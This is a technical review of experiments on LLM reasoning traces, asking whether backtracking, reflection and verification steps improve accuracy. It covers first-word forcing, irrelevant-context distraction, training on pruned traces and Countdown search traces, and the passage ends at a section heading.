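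The low scores of the later "waits" fit Liu and colleagues' finding that models tend to give lower probability to reflections that only confirm earlier work. Zeng and colleagues have broader evidence that the score is informative. Among responses to the same problem, those with a larger share of positive scores were more often right, even after they adjusted for length, average confidence and repetition. When they deleted 20% of the tokens from traces on MATH and had the model answer again, correctness fell by 2.6% if the deleted stretches were high-scoring, 1.1% if they were random and 0.8% if they were low-scoring. But the model was reading finished traces, so the hindsight problem applies here too.

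They then used the scores in reinforcement learning, rewarding high-scoring stretches and penalising the rest when a response ran too long. Qwen3-4B's average response fell from 6,132 tokens to 2,026, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. However, the test allowed only 8,192 tokens, and the original model's AIME responses averaged 7,683. Many of them probably hit the limit, which would have lowered the original model's score.

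### Does late backtracking cause failure?

Checks after the first answer are unlikely to be a major cause of failure. Kang and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and the final answers were less accurate than the first ones in only three. If backtracking does reduce accuracy, most of the harm must occur before the model reaches a correct answer.

Ballon and colleagues found that shorter traces were more accurate. They suggest that models reason at length because they are struggling, but acknowledge that they could not control for problem difficulty. On this view, late bursts occur because the model has not found a working approach and keeps changing course until it gives up or reaches its length limit.

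But a failed search may also make later success less likely. Feng and colleagues' deletion experiment suggests this, as does a test in which Ballon and colleagues passed unfinished traces to other, mostly stronger models. The test used only traces that gave a wrong answer at the cutoff. On GPQA Diamond, the new models reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when they continued from the first fifth of the trace, but in 26% to 50% when they continued from the first four-fifths. They also repeated the original wrong answer more often when given more of the trace. Part of the drop may occur because questions that a model still gets wrong after four-fifths of its trace are probably harder than those it gets wrong after one-fifth.

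A model may also get stuck on a problem it can solve. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* examined 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. The researchers cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases, so the models could solve most of these problems. The prompt may have helped simply by implying that something was wrong, and the researchers did not compare it with an ordinary second attempt.

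Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the deletion experiment on late bursts and adding fresh attempts at the same problems. If the model usually failed in every condition, the problems would probably be too hard for it. If deleting the burst alone raised accuracy, the burst itself would probably be harmful.

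## Starting the same model in a linear or a backtracking style

Researchers can change the style of a whole trace, not just the part after its first answer, by choosing its first word. They put "Okay" or "To" directly after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and the model writes the rest. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* uses this method on three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

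### Two styles in one model

These models learned from a mixture of long traces with backtracking from R1 and direct, linear answers from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. Nothing in the examples explains why a problem received one style or the other. The paper calls such a point a "fork in the road", where several continuations would work and the preceding text gives no reason to prefer one. It hypothesizes that a model trained on such forks comes to rely on a superficial cue, such as the first word.

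The researchers tested the general idea on chains of variables. In one example, *n* = 10, *m* = *n* + 12 and *l* = *n* + 19, and only the branch through *l* leads to the variable in the question. They trained two very small models on correct solutions that started from *n* and went straight to the right branch. The models became more confident in their choice of branch, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but their chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts eventually fell. When each solution began with a line explaining the choice of branch, that chance stayed close to 100%. This supports the worry that linear rewrites teach models to choose confidently without a good reason, one form of the hindsight problem.

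The researchers did not train a distilled model without V3's answers, so it is only an inference that the distilled models' linear style comes from V3. But the models clearly use both styles unprompted. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. The shortest averaged 263 tokens and tended to open with "To" or "First", while the longest averaged about 24,400 and tended to open with "Okay" or "Alright".

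### Accuracy and length by opening word

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* forced the same opening word on every problem in GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, so problem difficulty can't explain the differences between openings. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, longer traces and better scores. Accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on the opening, and trace length by a factor of up to 5.8.

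The paper shows the scores for each opening in charts. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the same three models, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table groups "Okay" and "Alright" as backtracking openings, and "To" and "First" as linear ones. FOLIO is a set of logic questions, each with the answer true, false or unknown. Token counts exclude the first 50 tokens of each trace.

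| Benchmark | Model | Backtracking opening, accuracy (%) | Linear opening, accuracy (%) | Backtracking, tokens | Linear, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen-1.5B | 88.5 | 82.8 | 1,609 | 118 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-7B | 95.0 | 92.0 | 1,139 | 120 |
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 88.5 | 71.3 | 1,504 | 108 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-1.5B | 78.0 | 66.5 | 3,503 | 354 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-7B | 88.3 | 75.8 | 2,960 | 333 |
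| MATH-500 | Llama-8B | 81.7 | 58.6 | 3,253 | 337 |
| FOLIO | Qwen-1.5B | 44.6 | 40.3 | 1,580 | 235 |
| FOLIO | Qwen-7B | 51.2 | 46.6 | 835 | 246 |
| FOLIO | Llama-8B | 49.1 | 43.5 | 934 | 201 |

The backtracking openings did better in all nine rows. Each model gained more on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K, and Llama gained the most on every benchmark. Results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were mixed. Qwen-1.5B scored 64.7% with backtracking openings and 67.9% with linear ones, while Qwen-7B scored 85.9% with backtracking openings and 84.4% with linear ones. The linear HumanEval scores are somewhat inflated because they leave out problems on which the original trace never finished.

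Lin and colleagues included harder problems. They forced "To" on two distilled Qwen models and averaged the results over AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 60% of its normal accuracy with traces 5.4 times shorter, and the 32-billion-parameter model kept 68% with traces 3.3 times shorter. By comparison, in the table, Qwen-7B's linear score on MATH-500 is 86% of its backtracking score.

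This is good evidence that the model's style affects its accuracy. The weights and the problem stay the same, the model reasons in its own words, and no editor who knows the answer chooses the steps. The method also disturbs the text less than word suppression does, since it sets only one word, which the model often chooses anyway. However, the opening changes much besides the amount of backtracking. On the two mathematics benchmarks, traces with backtracking openings were 7 to 10 times as long as those with linear openings. They also tend to restate the problem and spell out plans, and any of these differences could raise accuracy.

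### Where doubt helps and where it hurts

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* also tested two kinds of question on which the models tended to choose the wrong style when left to themselves. One was arithmetic in an unusual base. The models mostly answered in the linear style, and openings such as "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and the typical gain was smaller than this maximum.

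In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B is asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it opens with "First", adds 6 and 0 to get 6, and then adds 6 and 5 to get 11. It correctly converts 11 to one seven with a remainder of 4, but leaves out the 4 and answers 116. When it starts with "Okay", it converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, repeats the sum directly in base 7, and gives the right answer, 146. It then checks that 49 + 28 + 6 = 83.

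The second trace contains plenty of reflection, but none of it corrects a wrong answer. The model handled the remainder correctly the first time, perhaps because it began by restating how carrying works in base 7. So even this favourable example may show the benefit of careful working more than of backtracking.

The other kind of question asked for capital cities. On these, the models tended to reason at length by default, but linear openings worked better. For the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answers "Athens" at once if its trace starts with "The". If the trace starts with "Okay", it recalls Athens, then considers Thessaloniki, makes up a nickname and an island to support it, and finally answers "Thessaloniki". A companion article, *Reasoning modes*, gives an example about Vietnam in which a model rules out Hanoi, then writes "Wait, no, actually" and reverses that decision. In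 that trace, the self-correction only removes an error that the hesitant style had introduced.

The difference between the tasks makes sense because a model can check a sum by doing it another way, but has no calculation to check when it tries to recall a capital. Further reasoning mostly brings up other plausible cities, especially in a small model with an unreliable memory.

### Changing the first word later

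The first word might matter only because it shapes the next few sentences. Liu, Yan and colleagues tested this by letting a model write the beginning of a trace, replacing only the first word, and having the model continue. These are results on MATH-500 when they kept the next 49 tokens unchanged (accuracy in per cent, with the number of further tokens in brackets):

| Model | Linear, unedited | Linear, first word changed to "Okay" | Backtracking, first word changed to "First" | Backtracking, unedited |
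|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 66.5 (354) | 77.6 (2,806) | 76.0 (1,872) | 78.0 (3,503) |
| Qwen-7B | 75.8 (333) | 86.4 (1,786) | 87.1 (1,652) | 88.3 (2,960) |
| Llama-8B | 58.6 (337) | 78.1 (2,272) | 79.7 (2,253) | 81.7 (3,253) |

Changing the first word to "Okay" recovered 84% to 97% of the accuracy gap between the styles, even though the next 49 tokens were still in the linear style. So the word's effect doesn't depend entirely on the text right after it.

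Changing the first word to "First" made the rest of a backtracking trace 31% to 47% shorter but lowered accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.0 points. So much of the extra length adds little to accuracy, as Kang and colleagues found for checks after the first answer. In one grade-school problem about how many goldfish a shop has sold, Qwen-7B writes another 659 tokens after the original opening and repeatedly questions its correct answer of 110. With "First", it reaches 110 in 224 tokens without these checks. But the token limit may hide some of the loss in accuracy from shortening, as in the experiments that banned "wait".

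The researchers also tested how the first word continues to influence the output. They compared the next-token probabilities under "First" and "Okay", with the rest of the text held fixed. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total difference. The researchers then stopped the model from attending directly to the first word at sensitive positions. This shrank the gap in length between outputs with the two openings by 51% to 96% on the mathematics problems. The test measured length, not accuracy. All three models are distilled from R1, so models with other training may behave differently.

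### Irrelevant text that reduces checking

Text outside the trace can also change how much a model checks its work. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five large reasoning models the same problems alone and in the company of unrelated material. The material was either 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, an earlier exchange about another problem, or a second problem in the same prompt. These are the results with Shakespeare on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems:

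| Model | Alone, accuracy (%) | With Shakespeare, accuracy (%) | Alone, tokens | With Shakespeare, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Here the traces became 14% to 51% shorter. The largest reduction in the study was 74%, for Gemini on GPQA Diamond after an unrelated exchange, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Rodionov and colleagues also ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each with two of the models. Accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems and only slightly on the easy ones.

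Most of the missing text came from the end of the trace. On MATH-500, adding Shakespeare to the prompt made Qwen3-32B reach its first candidate answer 12% sooner and shortened the part after that answer by 36%. To check that the added text caused this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones from the same partial traces, with and without Shakespeare in the prompt. Without it, 21% of the traces ended within those tokens and 11% contained "Wait". With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, 46% ended and 5% contained "Wait". The model also rated its confidence higher when the irrelevant text was present, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that raising a model's internal estimate of success reduces backtracking.

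Missing checks explain only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the traces written with Shakespeare in the prompt. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with Shakespeare removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5 improved less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with Shakespeare and 69.3% without, and stayed well below its normal 74.5%. So a check works better without the distraction, even on the same trace.

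A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on examples with irrelevant text until its traces stayed at nearly their normal length, but this did not restore the quality of its reasoning. On MATH-500, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training, and 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation lowered it by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before.

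### Separating style from length

Lin and colleagues controlled for length by comparing the two styles after the same number of tokens. They extracted an internal direction from pairs of linear and backtracking traces and used it to steer four models towards the linear style. They then cut ordinary traces to the same length and made the models answer. The steered traces scored 8 to 11 points higher on average. Steering towards backtracking produced longer traces with more checks and raised accuracy 0.5 to 1.5 points above normal. The linear style is thus more accurate when tokens are limited, but the ordinary traces in this comparison were cut off before the models could finish searching.

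Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, deal with this problem by recording whether each run has finished when they compare them. They gave Qwen3-14B questions from MMLU-Pro with and without an instruction to be concise and reach a usable answer early. After 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5% with the instruction and 59.7% without it. Among pairs where neither run had finished, the gain was 2.7 points, so the instruction seems to have improved the early reasoning as well as making the model stop sooner. After 2,048 tokens, there was no clear gain.

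Carlon and colleagues compared the built-in reasoning effort settings of gpt-oss models. Answers from finished low- and medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from high-effort traces of the same length. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from low- and medium-effort runs finishing earlier, and the differences between unfinished runs were small and mixed. High effort could still reach higher final accuracy when it had enough tokens to finish.

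The same comparison for "Okay" and "To" would show whether the linear style produces better reasoning at a given length or only finishes sooner. It would not show whether the final advantage of "Okay" comes from backtracking or from using more tokens. To test that, researchers could give the linear style the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, one backtracking trace from Qwen-7B uses about as many tokens as eight linear traces, so a fair test would compare one "Okay" trace with a majority vote among eight "To" traces.

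Comparing traces at equal budgets does not show which habits in the "Okay" trace are useful. To test backtracking, researchers could start every trace with "Okay", steer half of them away from backtracking, and have the model spell out its working so that both halves are equally long. Length would then be unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy in the steered half, but researchers would also need to check that the steering had not damaged the reasoning in other ways.

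## Training on traces with reflection or exploration deleted

When researchers alter a trace in the middle of a problem, accuracy may fall because the text is unfamiliar as well as because steps are missing. Retraining separates these causes because a model can adapt to the edited text during training. Researchers delete one kind of step from many finished traces, train a student model on the remainder, and let it generate freely on new problems. The student may learn to manage without the missing steps, or it may keep producing them. The experiment therefore measures how useful the steps are as training data, not whether the original model needed them to find the answer. The hindsight problem remains, as it does for training on linear rewrites, but here the surviving sentences mostly keep their original wording.

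### Deleting checks or deleting calculations

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, compared the value of checks with the value of the reasoning they check. Their students were R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers edited a collection of about 17,000 traces and trained the students further on the result:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each trace into steps with logical or mathematical content and connecting phrases such as "Now I need to check".
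2. It linked the steps with arrows into a logic graph, much like the graphs in Yuan and colleagues' pruning experiment.
3. The student, before its new training, scored steps that had one arrow in and one arrow out. The score is the perplexity of the passage without the step minus its perplexity with the step. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a low score means that the model hardly misses the step.
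4. A program deleted the lowest-scoring steps from the whole trace, from the reasoning only, or from the verification only.

The clearest results come from deleting every step of a given kind. These are average accuracies over five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Deleted from the traces | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| All verification steps | 62.9 | 63.0 |
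| All reasoning steps | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| All steps of both kinds | 10.4 | 18.1 |

Deleting all the verification raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but more than half of the Llama student's gain comes from six extra correct answers on the 40 AMC problems. On MATH-500, the two students gained 3.0 and 3.2 points. Deleting only some of the verification gave no clear benefit. The Llama student then scored between 53.6% and 57.1%, below its result with full traces, and the Qwen student scored between 57.3% and 59.0%, slightly above its result with full traces. The paper is inconsistent about whether its pruning ratio is the share of steps deleted or kept, so we can't tell from these partial results how the effect changes with the amount deleted.

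The two student models probably kept checking their work after training on traces without verification. Their responses were only 6% and 10% shorter, and both models had already learned to check from R1's traces. The result suggests that such models don't need more examples of checking, but it doesn't show that a model could do without learning to check at all.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted only the connecting phrases inside the verification and left the calculations in place. Average accuracy fell to 31.8% and 30.4%, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that these phrases have a negligible effect. *OpenThoughts* also reported large losses after deleting words such as "wait". But Zhao and colleagues' scores look suspicious because both students solved just one of the 40 AMC problems while still solving 28.3% of the harder AIME problems. Part of the drop may come from errors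 in answer formatting or marking.

### Deleting more or fewer reflections

Verification and reasoning make up different amounts of a trace, so deleting all of one is not comparable with deleting all of the other. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of deleted steps and varied how many of them were reflections, which they identified by words such as "wait", "reconsider" and "wrong". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on traces from LIMO, a small collection of long solutions in which 30.2% of steps were reflective.

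Lyu and colleagues used two methods to choose which steps to delete. LLMLingua-2, a model trained to predict which words a summary should keep, tended to delete many reflections, while a method based on how unlikely each step is according to a language model deleted fewer. They then made each method delete reflections at the other's rate, while still ranking steps by its own scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "General" combines GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

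| Method | Reflections deleted | Mathematics, 30% of steps deleted | General, 30% deleted | Mathematics, 50% deleted | General, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | More | 23.8 | 38.2 | 27.2 | 39.9 |
| LLMLingua-2 | Fewer (forced) | 25.4 | 35.9 | 27.0 | 38.1 |
| Surprise | Fewer | 22.0 | 40.5 | 27.1 | 42.0 |
| Surprise | More (forced) | 23.3 | 38.8 | 27.7 | 40.5 |

With full traces, the student scored 27.1% on mathematics and 40.4% on the general questions. Across eight comparisons, deleting more reflections rather than fewer sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, with an average gain of 0.2 points. Lyu and colleagues call the differences insignificant but report no statistical test. Chance variation is evidently large, since every mathematics score is higher with half of the steps deleted than with 30% deleted.

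The unforced rows also have a problem, because all eight of their scores match the paper's results for deleting single words, not whole steps. If the paper's step-level scores belong there instead, the average advantage of deleting more reflections becomes 1.1 points, which is still small compared with the variation. The experiment makes a large effect in either direction unlikely for this student, but it can't rule out a small one. A student that solves only a quarter of the mathematics problems also may not be able to make much use of reflection.

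Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A long trace states its main results several times, in reflections and elsewhere, so a student can still learn the solution when many of these statements are missing. Their comparison with short traces, in which only 0.57% of the steps were reflective, fits this explanation. Deleting half of the steps from the short traces lowered mathematics accuracy from 67.1% to between 31.2% and 49.0%, depending on the method. The same cut to the long traces changed it from 27.1% to between 23.4% and 28.7%. The two tests used different problems, but the short traces clearly had less that could be removed without lowering accuracy.

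The paper goes further and argues that all the methods keep the same "backbone" of essential steps. Its figures don't support this. It measures the overlap between two sets of steps as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. If two methods each keep a share *p* of the steps at random, the expected overlap is

*p* / (2 − *p*)

With half of the steps kept, the overlap expected by chance is 0.33. The reported overlap between LLMLingua-2 and the other two methods is 0.36 and 0.38, and with less deletion it is at or slightly below chance. The steps LLMLingua-2 kept were therefore almost independent of those the other methods kept, yet on long traces the students trained on them did about as well as the others. This is good evidence that many steps are interchangeable, but not that the methods identified a common core of steps.

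### Branching inherited from a teacher

Exploration may be more harmful as teaching material than checking, because a student can pick up the habit of changing course without the skill of knowing when to. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained four base models on correct traces for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. One version of each student learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces and the other from those of gpt-oss-120b. These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

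| Student | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Traces from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The student models predicted R1's text more easily during training but solved fewer new problems. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on response length closed the gap.

To look for a cause, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 label the steps in 100 traces from each teacher. R1's traces averaged 260 steps and gpt-oss's averaged 113. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued an existing one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. R1 followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The difference carried over to Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024 problems, the version trained on R1's traces was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with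 another than the version trained on gpt-oss traces. In one example, the R1-trained version repeatedly writes "perhaps" about where two parabolas meet and develops almost none of the suggestions.

The two teachers differ in much besides branching, so Li and colleagues also compared subsets of R1's traces. They ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively", and trained students for the same number of steps on different parts of the ranking:

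| R1 traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 49.5 |
| All but the fifth with the most branching | 59.4 | 51.2 |
| Half with the least branching | 59.6 | 50.7 |
| Half with the most branching | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| All but the longest fifth | 54.5 | 44.4 |

Students did better when trained on the less branching traces, despite having fewer examples. Removing the longest traces made them do worse, so the gain doesn't come from shortening. This is better evidence against frequent branching than the comparison of teachers, but the filter removes whole traces and may select for other qualities, such as how well R1 handled the problem. For both students, filtering also closed less than half of the gap between the two teachers.

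### Deleting steps at random

Li and colleagues next deleted a random 10% of the steps in every trace and retrained the students. Students trained on R1's traces lost little accuracy and sometimes gained some, while those trained on gpt-oss traces lost more. In further tests on Qwen3-8B, they deleted 20% and 30% of the steps and found the same contrast. With 20% deleted from R1's traces, the student's score on BeyondAIME, a set of problems harder than AIME's, rose by 5% relative to its original score. The paper shows most of the other changes only in charts.

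Repetition could produce this contrast. Suppose that a solution depends on 20 results and that the trace states each one *r* times, in separate steps. If a program deletes each step with probability *d*, the chance that every result survives somewhere is

(1 − *d*ʳ)²⁰

| Steps deleted | Each result stated once | Stated twice | Stated three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 44% | 85% |
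| 30% | 0.08% | 15% | 58% |

So a little repetition protects a trace from a lot of random deletion. But a trace full of useless branches would also survive well, since many of the deleted steps would come from branches the solution never uses. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their experiment can't distinguish the two, because R1's longer traces may contain both more repetition and more dead ends.

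### Deleting what follows the conclusion

Text that comes after the solution is the easiest to remove without breaking the argument. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, removed only this part. They collected 4,780 problems with correct traces from Qwen3-235B and from a DeepSeek model. An editing model, Qwen3.5-27B, marked the point where a trace had supported its answer sufficiently. A program then deleted the rest of the reasoning and kept the final answer. All earlier backtracking stayed in. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GSM8K, with the average response length in tokens in brackets:

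| Student | Source of traces | Full traces | Text after the conclusion deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen | 36.3% (3,479) | 45.7% (1,906) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek | 41.1% (4,967) | 49.8% (1,942) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen | 81.4% (520) | 83.5% (499) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 81.3% (511) | 83.3% (443) |

The small Llama student gained about 9 points, on all three benchmarks. The larger Qwen student gained 2, mostly from solving two or three more AMC problems. Size may not be the main reason for the difference, because the Qwen student wrote about 500 tokens per problem whichever traces it trained on. It had hardly learned to reason at length, so it had few unnecessary checks to remove.

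Llama may have gained largely because it finished more of its responses. He and colleagues print part of a response from a student trained on full traces, about a driver who turns back for home. The student alternates between 315 and 175 miles until it runs out of tokens. Both numbers are wrong (the correct answer is 45 miles), so the passage shows a small model caught in a loop of rechecking, though the researchers present it as a model that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The tests also had the models choose the most probable token every time, which tends to encourage loops.

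Shortening alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers trained a small model to imitate the editor's cuts, and Llama scored 49.3% after training on DeepSeek traces cut this way. When they instead removed endings at random, with the same average length, Llama scored 29.0%, well below its result with full traces.

These findings seem to contradict those of Kang and colleagues, whose student models learned more from traces with six candidate answers than from traces with one. But Kang and colleagues cut traces at the first candidate answer, whether or not the trace had justified it, while the editor here kept whatever it classified as necessary. Their reflective traces were also longer.

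### Traces the student wrote itself

A student may lose less from deletion if the remaining text is already in its own style. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *STOP*, tested this with the same two distilled models as Zhao and colleagues. They drew 1,000 mathematics questions and collected correct traces from each student and from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the earliest passage that gave a correct answer to the question, and a program deleted everything after it. In the Qwen student's own traces, this left 57% of the text. Averaged over both students and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, GSM8K and MATH-500), accuracy in per cent was:

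| Training traces | Written by the student | Written by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.1 | 33.3 |
| Cut after the first correct conclusion | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Cut at a random point | 61.9 | 26.6 |

Without any further training, the students averaged 71.6%. Training on R1's traces cut that by more than half, while training on final answers with no reasoning lowered it less, to 54.7%. The columns differ in the number of training passes as well as in who wrote the traces. The students went through their own traces six times and R1's only twice, which Xu and colleagues chose because more passes over R1's traces made the results worse.

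Length may have contributed too. After training on R1's full traces, the Qwen student averaged 14,854 tokens on AIME problems, close to the limit of 16,384. Training examples were limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of R1's longer traces may have lost their endings, and the students may have learned from them not to stop. Cutting R1's traces after the first correct conclusion would have reduced this problem, which may be why it helped so much. The result also depends on the small amount of data, since Li and colleagues trained base models to reason well with half a million of R1's traces.

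In the table, students trained on cut versions of their own traces scored 3.5 points lower than those trained on the full versions. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash choosing where to cut, the order reversed, with 72.5% for full traces and 76.2% for cut ones. The choice of cuts shouldn't affect students trained on full traces, yet their average differed by 3.6 points between the two experiments. On AIME, the Llama student solved 18 of the 30 problems in one and 12 in the other. The two experiments combined give 74.3% for full traces and 74.4% for cut ones, so deleting about 40% of the text had no detectable effect on accuracy. Training on cut traces made responses about a third shorter in both experiments.

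The students changed where they stopped more than how they searched. On medium-difficulty MATH-500 problems, the Qwen student first stated its final answer at almost the same depth in the reasoning as before, but the number of segments after that point fell from 12.1 to 5.8. Verification fell from 30.9% to 24.0% of all segments and backtracking from 7.9% to 4.3%, while exploration rose from 23.1% to 32.6%.

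### Useless, or repeated elsewhere?

Whether a complete solution survived the deletion explains many of the conflicts between these results. Students did badly when traces lost all their reasoning steps or were cut at random points, but did as well as before, or better, when the deletion spared the route to the answer. Where the deleted text comes from matters more than how much is deleted. Lyu and colleagues deleted half of the steps, scattered through long traces, with little loss. The random cuts in Xu and colleagues' experiment also removed about half of a trace on average, but they removed every statement of a result after the cut, often including the only one.

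The studies also define reflection differently, so deleting it could remove very different shares of a trace. By Lyu and colleagues' keyword count, reflection makes up almost a third of the steps in LIMO's traces. Under Li and colleagues' labels, most of the hesitation in R1's traces counts as new proposals, so verification and backtracking together make up less than 5% of the steps.

Reflections may be removable because they are useless, or because they contain real information that the trace also states elsewhere. If they are useless, deleting them should do less harm than deleting the same number of other steps. Zhao and colleagues' results fit that prediction, but they didn't hold the number of deleted steps equal. Lyu and colleagues did, and found no clear difference, which favours the second explanation. A check that confirms an answer repeats the answer by definition, and often the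 calculation too.

Repetition in the traces explains why student models lose little from deletion, but the habits they learn from the traces better explain why some of them improve. A model trained on traces that recheck a finished answer learns to do the same, and a weak model may then fail to stop, as the 3-billion-parameter Llama apparently did. Training on a passage can therefore teach a bad habit even when the passage is informative.

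Neither reading implies that students could do without reflection altogether. Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used students that already knew how to check and backtrack, and He and colleagues kept all the backtracking before the conclusion. Researchers could test the two readings directly by sorting reflections by whether their results appear elsewhere in the trace, then deleting equal numbers of each kind. If reflection is useless, neither deletion should hurt the student. If deletion is harmless only when the trace repeats the deleted results, accuracy should fall only when those results appear nowhere else.

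## Learning from search traces or from direct solutions in puzzles

Some student models in the retraining experiments could already backtrack, and a keyword list or another model had to identify the reflections. Experiments with puzzles avoid both problems. A program solves the puzzle and records every step of its search, and removing the dead ends leaves a direct solution. Researchers can train one new model on the full records and another on only the direct solutions, so the second is never trained on backtracking. The direct solutions still benefit from hindsight, but both models must then solve new puzzles without it.

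### One puzzle written two ways

In this version of Countdown, the player must use each of four numbers exactly once to reach a target. There are six pairs to choose from at the first move, three at the second and one at the third, with four operations each time:

(6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 possible sequences

Depth-first search follows one sequence of moves at a time until it reaches the target or runs out of numbers. If a sequence fails, it returns to the most recent point that still has an untried move. It also skips moves that seem to lead too far from the target.

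Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give an example with the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. In simplified form, the search trace is:

1. 96 − 78 = 18. This leaves 11, 22 and 18.
2. 22 − 11 = 11. This leaves 18 and 11.
3. 18 − 11 = 7. Not 16, so back to 18 and 11.
4. 18 + 11 = 29. Not 16, so back to 11, 22 and 18.
5. 18 − 11 = 7. This leaves 22 and 7.
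6. 22 − 7 = 15. Not 16, so back to 22 and 7.
7. 22 + 7 = 29. Not 16, so back to 11, 22 and 18.
8. 22 ÷ 11 = 2. This leaves 18 and 2.
9. 18 − 2 = 16. Solved.

The direct solution keeps only lines 1, 8 and 9:

> 96 − 78 = 18. 22 ÷ 11 = 2. 18 − 2 = 16.

### Search traces win when each model has one attempt

The idea of training on such records goes back to *Stream of Search (SoS)* by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024). They trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown puzzles. One model learned from direct solutions. The other learned from the traces of 12 search programs, some depth-first and others breadth-first (comparing several moves at each stage before going further).

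On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.27% of puzzles and the direct model solved 25.73%. The search model did better even though the programs had failed on 43% of its training puzzles, which left it about 285,000 correct solutions to train on, compared with 500,000 for the direct model.

Further training on the search model's own attempts, with rewards for correct ones, added another 5 to 6 points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs they had first learned to imitate could solve.

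But the search model could try many solutions in a single attempt, because its trace could run to 4,096 tokens and counted as right if it contained a correct solution anywhere. The direct model tried only one sequence of three operations. The result shows that many tries succeed more often than one, which would be true even if backtracking were an inefficient way to make them.

### Comparing at equal computation

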